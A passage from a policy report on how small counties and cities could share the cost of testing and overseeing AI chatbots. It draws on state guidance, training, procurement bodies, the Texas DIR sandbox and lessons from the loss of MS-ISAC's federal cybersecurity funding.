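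Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. In the model, the firms can make worse hires overall when both use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. A firm that judges independently can find good applicants whom the other overlooked. Counties don't compete for residents in this way, so the result applies less directly to them than does the problem of people whom every system gets wrong.

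Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for that problem in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found some cases that every available system got wrong. Individual systems improved over time, but this rarely reduced the shared failures.

Models from different vendors can make the same mistakes, so buying from several vendors helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than random guessing would produce. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

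Using the same chatbot does make mistakes easier to fix, since one correction by the vendor can reach every county. To limit shared errors, the pool could publish the questions each chatbot got wrong after retiring them from the test. A county could then check whether its second-choice chatbot makes the same mistakes as its first. The pool could also ask members to keep a phone line open to caseworkers, whose mistakes would probably be different from the chatbot's.

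## What state help provides, and whether it lasts

A shared question bank needs someone to run it and keep paying for it. State governments are obvious candidates because they have tax money, legal authority and technology staff. Small local governments have also tended to save money most clearly when they handed a service to a higher tier of government. A state can publish guidance, train local employees, negotiate contracts that local governments may use, or lend out experts and test facilities. On AI, states have mostly published guidance and run courses.

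### Guidance

On November 12, 2026, the Georgia Technology Authority, the state's technology agency, released a 53-page Local Government AI Playbook for cities and counties that lack AI staff. The playbook advises them to write policies, list the AI they already have, form an oversight committee and train employees before they buy anything (Quinlan, 2026, *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*). Departments can then try out ideas within those rules, starting with a problem they need to solve.

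The list may be the most useful step, because the playbook tells governments to look for AI features inside software they already own, such as permitting systems and document tools. In the hypothetical county, that search could turn up a benefits chatbot that the case-management vendor added in a routine update. For AI agents, the playbook recommends few permissions at first, a person's approval for consequential actions, detailed logs and a quick way to switch the system off.

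The county still has to do all of this itself. In a place with three IT staff, the oversight committee might be those three plus the caseworker and the county's lawyer. The playbook includes templates for evaluating projects, but no template can show whether a particular chatbot gives the right appeal deadline. Local governments can also ignore the advice, since Georgia's binding AI rules apply to state agencies, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *About GTA's AI Program*.

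Washington State has a simpler form of guidance. The Municipal Research and Services Center collects AI policies from the state's cities and counties, so a small city can start from one that a neighbour has already tried (StateTech, *New Guidance Offers a Blueprint for Local Government AI Governance*, 2026).

Texas has made some of its guidance compulsory. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, which took effect in September 2025, requires local governments to adopt the state's AI code of ethics and its minimum standards for high-stakes systems, meaning those that make or could change a decision about who gets a government service. The standards must require governments to document how such a system performs before they deploy it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its use. A vendor's material update to an eligibility system should therefore prompt a new assessment,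 which requires the county to know about the update.

The act includes no money for local staff to do this, although it requires the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) to advise local governments on buying and managing high-stakes systems. It also gives local governments less power than state agencies, since its procedure for cancelling a contract when a vendor breaks the rules mentions only the agencies. The standards probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that explains benefits without deciding who gets them, but the county would have to post a notice about it. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that DIR has published a template for the notice and doesn't ask governments to send completed ones back for review.

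### Training

Texas also requires certain state and local employees to take a certified AI awareness course every year. By early May 2026, DIR had certified 57 courses and turned down 21. By August it had certified more than 100, and its own free course on YouTube had more than 60,000 views, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. New Jersey developed a free course with the training organisation InnovateUS. The course has had more than 13,000 participants, according to Route Fifty's *New Jersey’s New Year’s resolution to tap AI for better service delivery* (2025), and the State of New Jersey says more than 25 other states and local partners use it.

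Courses can be pooled as well as templates can, but these mostly teach employees to use AI. To be certified in Texas, a course must explain how AI might relate to an employee's duties and teach good practice in operating it. The invented county's caseworker would learn not to paste a resident's letter into a free chatbot, which is useful, but she probably wouldn't learn to read a test report or write questions that expose a bad chatbot. The numbers of participants and views don't show whether anybody now catches more wrong answers.

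### Contracts and test facilities

Since 2004, Colorado has had a public body, the Statewide Internet Portal Authority (SIPA), that helps local governments buy technology. Its *Working with SIPA* (2023) explains that the legislature made the authority independent of state departments. SIPA negotiates the contract for Colorado's online portal on behalf of state and local governments, and it works with cities, counties, schools and special districts, some of them tiny. A body like this could write contract terms for AI once for hundreds of small places, but those terms, like other cooperative contracts, wouldn't show how often a product is wrong.

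Texas has come closest to giving governments a shared place to test AI. Its Department of Information Resources (DIR) runs a "sandbox", a controlled environment in which governments can try AI systems before deploying them. To take part, a vendor must describe its system, assess the risks to the public and plan for any harm that testing reveals. The vendor then gives governments secure access to the system under DIR's oversight, and both sides report performance measures every quarter. Buyers often have to sign a contract before they can test a system, so the sandbox would be a real gain for a small county.

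No county seems to have used the sandbox yet. In August 2026, GovTech reported that DIR had begun early work with six state agencies and that several others were interested. Local governments qualify as DIR customers under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4553* if DIR's director decides that serving them is in the state's interest. They may also be able to apply as a group, because the 2025 act lets DIR run the sandbox as a "statewide technology center". The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 2054.3851* allows two or more local governments with a formal agreement to join such a centre together. Thirty counties could then load their own web pages into one vendor's chatbot and see where it failed.

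Money would limit how many could do so. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reports that DIR has asked for about $7.1 million for AI work over two years, which has to cover governance, training and advisory boards as well as the sandbox. Even if DIR spent the whole sum on Texas's nearly 1,500 counties and cities, each would get about $2,400 a year, less than the $3,000 it would cost the invented county to check one chatbot locally.

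| Kind of help | General testing | Local testing | Contract terms | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (Georgia, Texas) | No | Templates for evaluating projects | Texas must advise on vendors' duties | Advice on logs and lists of systems |
| Training (Texas, New Jersey) | No | No | No | Basic awareness |
| Contracts (Colorado) | No | No | Yes | Only what the vendor must report |
| Test facilities (Texas) | Possible | Possible, if the state admits local governments | No | Only during the trial |

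### What the states have to spare

States are short of experts too. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed the officials who lead AI work in 33 states and territories and published the results on November 17, 2026. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents said their state had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges. Only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own, and just over half could enforce it.

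By contrast, 97% had developed AI policies or guidance. States can therefore offer localities many documents but few staff. At one analyst for every three counties, as in the earlier estimate, Georgia would need 53 analysts to cover its 159 counties, even without serving its cities. Rueter (2026) reports in *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI 'Guardrails' With Darwin* that the state made a deal in June with Darwin AI, a start-up, to meet some of its own needs.

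The AI officers' positions may not be secure either. Three-quarters of the respondents were the first to hold their role as currently defined, and most of the roles came from a directive by the state's chief information officer, whose successor could drop them. New Jersey tried to avoid this in January 2026 by passing a law that made its innovation office a permanent authority, and the incoming governor kept the office's head (New Jersey Innovation Authority, *Innovation Updates*, 2026).

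States could cheaply share one kind of expert work, their reviews of proposed AI uses. Of the respondents, 83% said their state had a process for agencies to submit proposed uses of AI for review. If a state has already reviewed a benefits chatbot for its welfare department, sending the findings to every county would cost almost nothing. The state would need the vendor's permission to share anything confidential, and the counties would still have to check their heating funds.

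New Jersey shares its software in a similar way. It publishes the code for the AI assistant its employees use, which had more than 20,000 users by June 2026, according to the New Jersey Innovation Authority. A city with engineers could run a copy, but a three-person IT office would struggle to.

### When free cybersecurity ended

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when outside funding stops. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which dates from the early 2000s and began to receive federal money in 2005. According to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026), MS-ISAC shared information about threats, helped members respond to attacks and ran a security operations centre, at no cost to members. Small offices could hardly have provided this for themselves, since three IT staff can't watch a network overnight.

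The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ended its support on September 30, 2025. One of its officials said this put power "directly into the hands" of state and local partners, who could use the agency's own services and advisers instead (Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025)). The Major County Sheriffs of America (2025) had warned in August that rural and small communities would become more vulnerable. The Trump administration has also made heavy cuts to CISA since early 2025, leaving many state and local officials unsure how far they can rely on it.

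CIS turned to membership fees based on each member's budget. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the lowest fee, for members with budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year. States can also buy a membership that covers all their local governments.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day it lost its federal funding. By June 2026 membership had fallen about 70%, to 5,618, according to a later Cybersecurity Dive article. It kept 41% of the states and territories and about 30% of its other members. Some of the members it lost had probably never used it much. Thousands of local governments had neither cancelled their membership nor paid for it, and CIS was starting by removing those that used few of its services. The GovAI Coalition's count of over 900 agencies may also include many members that make little use of it.

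Others left for lack of money. Washington State withdrew because of a budget deficit, cutting off nearly 500 local bodies that had relied on its membership. After reviewing its own cybersecurity programmes, Kentucky decided the fee was poor value. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year when the charges began.

It isn't clear whether the smallest members left fastest. In June, MS-ISAC had 1,592 members with budgets under $25 million, and CIS gave 254 of them free or discounted membership, but Cybersecurity Dive gives no earlier figure for this group. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties said the fees weren't an issue of large counties versus small ones, because larger counties have more demands on their money. Still, without a discount, the lowest fee is 0.3% of a village's $500,000 budget but only 0.006% of a county's $24 million budget.

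State membership protected many of them. Eleven states had committed to covering all their localities by February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and 15 had done so by June. Those 15 states brought in 2,895 organisations, just over half of MS-ISAC's remaining local members. Town clerks in those states didn't have to find $1,495 or persuade their councils that threat reports were worth the money.

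The pool's work seems to have declined less than its membership. Its data on attacks come from members' security devices, and the number of devices fell only slightly, so the members who left had probably supplied few of them. CIS's chief executive says the information is as good as before, though the centre has cut staff and new members now get an automated tour instead of a welcome session with a person. A pool can thus lose thousands of small members and still produce good reports for those who remain, so the quality of its reports doesn't show whether the places with the least expertise still receive them.

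An AI pool would have more trouble keeping up its work, because the cost of testing doesn't fall when members leave. In the earlier example, testing ten chatbots after every update cost $1.8 million a year, or $2,000 for each of 900 agencies. If 70% of them left, the remaining 270 would each have to pay $6,667, and some would leave too. The pool could instead test fewer chatbots, but it would be worth less to its members.

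CIS has meanwhile started to help with AI. Its *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* (2026), developed with MS-ISAC members, include sample policies, worksheets and templates.

### Illinois sends people

Free services don't always reach the offices that need them. In 2018, the director of Illinois's State Board of Elections said that only 25% of local jurisdictions had signed up for MS-ISAC's notices, which were free at the time. A news report mistook this figure for the share taking part in the state's new cyber navigator programme, and Capitol Fax's *Just 25 percent of local election commissions have fully signed on* (2018) includes the board's correction.

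Illinois set up that programme after Russian agents broke into its voter registration system in 2016 and stole the personal information of more than 70,000 people. Nine "navigators" with technical backgrounds were to help the state's 108 local election offices, at a cost of $5 million to $5.5 million a year from federal election grants (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facing Foreign Election Foes, States Hire Cyber Navigators* (2021)). According to the elections board's *Submission for the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) Clearinghouse Award*, it divided the state into zones with two navigators each, who visit the offices in their zone and try to build enough trust to help officials make sense of cybersecurity.

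The law gives election offices strong reasons to accept the navigators' help. Under FindLaw's *§ 5/1A-55. Cyber security efforts*, an office that doesn't take part can't receive the state's grants from the federal election money. Under FindLaw's *§ 1-18. Cybersecurity*, every office must have a risk assessment through the navigators every two years. The programme also came to require participation in MS-ISAC, so the navigators could bring offices into a larger pool that most had ignored.

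There appears to be no independent evaluation of whether the navigators made elections safer. State rules reproduced by GreenInfo call for an annual report on the programme's effectiveness, but the programme writes it. Success would also be hard to measure, because successful attacks on election offices are rare, so a year without one proves little. The best available measure might be how many offices fixed the weaknesses identified in their assessments.

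Sending people costs far more than sending alerts. The navigator programme cost about $46,000 to $51,000 per election office a year. Nine salaries can't account for all of that, so the money presumably paid for other security work too. CIS spent about $1 million a month subsidising MS-ISAC in 2025, or roughly $650 per member over the year. Each navigator covered 12 offices. If a state assigned AI analysts to counties at the same rate, each county would get only about a quarter of the time it needs to review and monitor ten AI systems.

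An AI navigator might spend that time teaching the caseworker to run the 20-question check, reading the worst transcripts with her and calling the vendor about anything they found. This is close to the hub-and-spoke model that Kawakami and her colleagues propose. Such help might be enough for the caseworker to use the results of a shared test, though the county still wouldn't have its own expert.

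### Which funding has lasted

The navigator programme continued after its first funding ended. The Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Navigator Program* says that the state recently took over paying the staff and is extending their work to other local governments. Other arrangements have lasted longer.

| Who pays | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | MS-ISAC from 2005 | Free for 20 years, then the money stopped |
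| Each member | MS-ISAC since 2025 | About 2,700 local members by June 2026 |
| State, for all its localities | MS-ISAC in 15 states | Another 2,895 members, as long as each state keeps paying |
| Federal grants, then the state | Illinois's navigators | Running since 2018, now with wider duties |
| Probably income from services | Colorado's portal authority | Running since 2004 |
| Members sharing the costs | LOGIS in Minnesota | Running since 1972 |

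The authority in Colorado probably funds itself from what it earns. In April 2026 its director told legislators, "We are not asking for any money," according to an AI-written summary of the hearing (Citizen Portal, *Statewide Internet Portal Authority highlights accessibility gains, grant programs and procurement help*, 2026). The authority and LOGIS both provide things that members would otherwise have to buy, such as websites and payroll software. A town that stopped paying LOGIS would soon notice, but a town that dropped an AI testing service might notice nothing until a resident lost a benefit.

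These examples also make pooling look more durable than it is, because pools that collapsed in the 1980s are harder to find than those that survived. But the evidence favours attaching AI oversight to a service that members already need, and having the state pay for all its localities at once. LOGIS could add the cost of an AI reviewer to a bill its members already pay. The GovAI Coalition, which is becoming a nonprofit, has no such bill, and its core grant lasts three years.

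Having the state pay only moves the risk to the state's budget, as Washington's withdrawal showed. Much state help also depends on federal money. NASCIO's top request to Congress for the coming year is to restore a cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*). State security chiefs also have more to do than before, because attackers increasingly use AI tools and states are asking the chiefs to help them adopt AI guidelines (Deloitte, 2026).

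How much a county keeps when the help ends depends on the kind of help. It can use a playbook or contract template for years, with some updating. Training helps only until the trained employees leave. A test result goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, and a monitoring service stops as soon as its funding ends. Small governments would therefore first lose the help they find hardest to replace. An AI pool could prepare by keeping a year's costs in reserve, or $1.8 million in the earlier example. If its funding stopped, members would then have a full budget cycle to find money for the fee or find a replacement.
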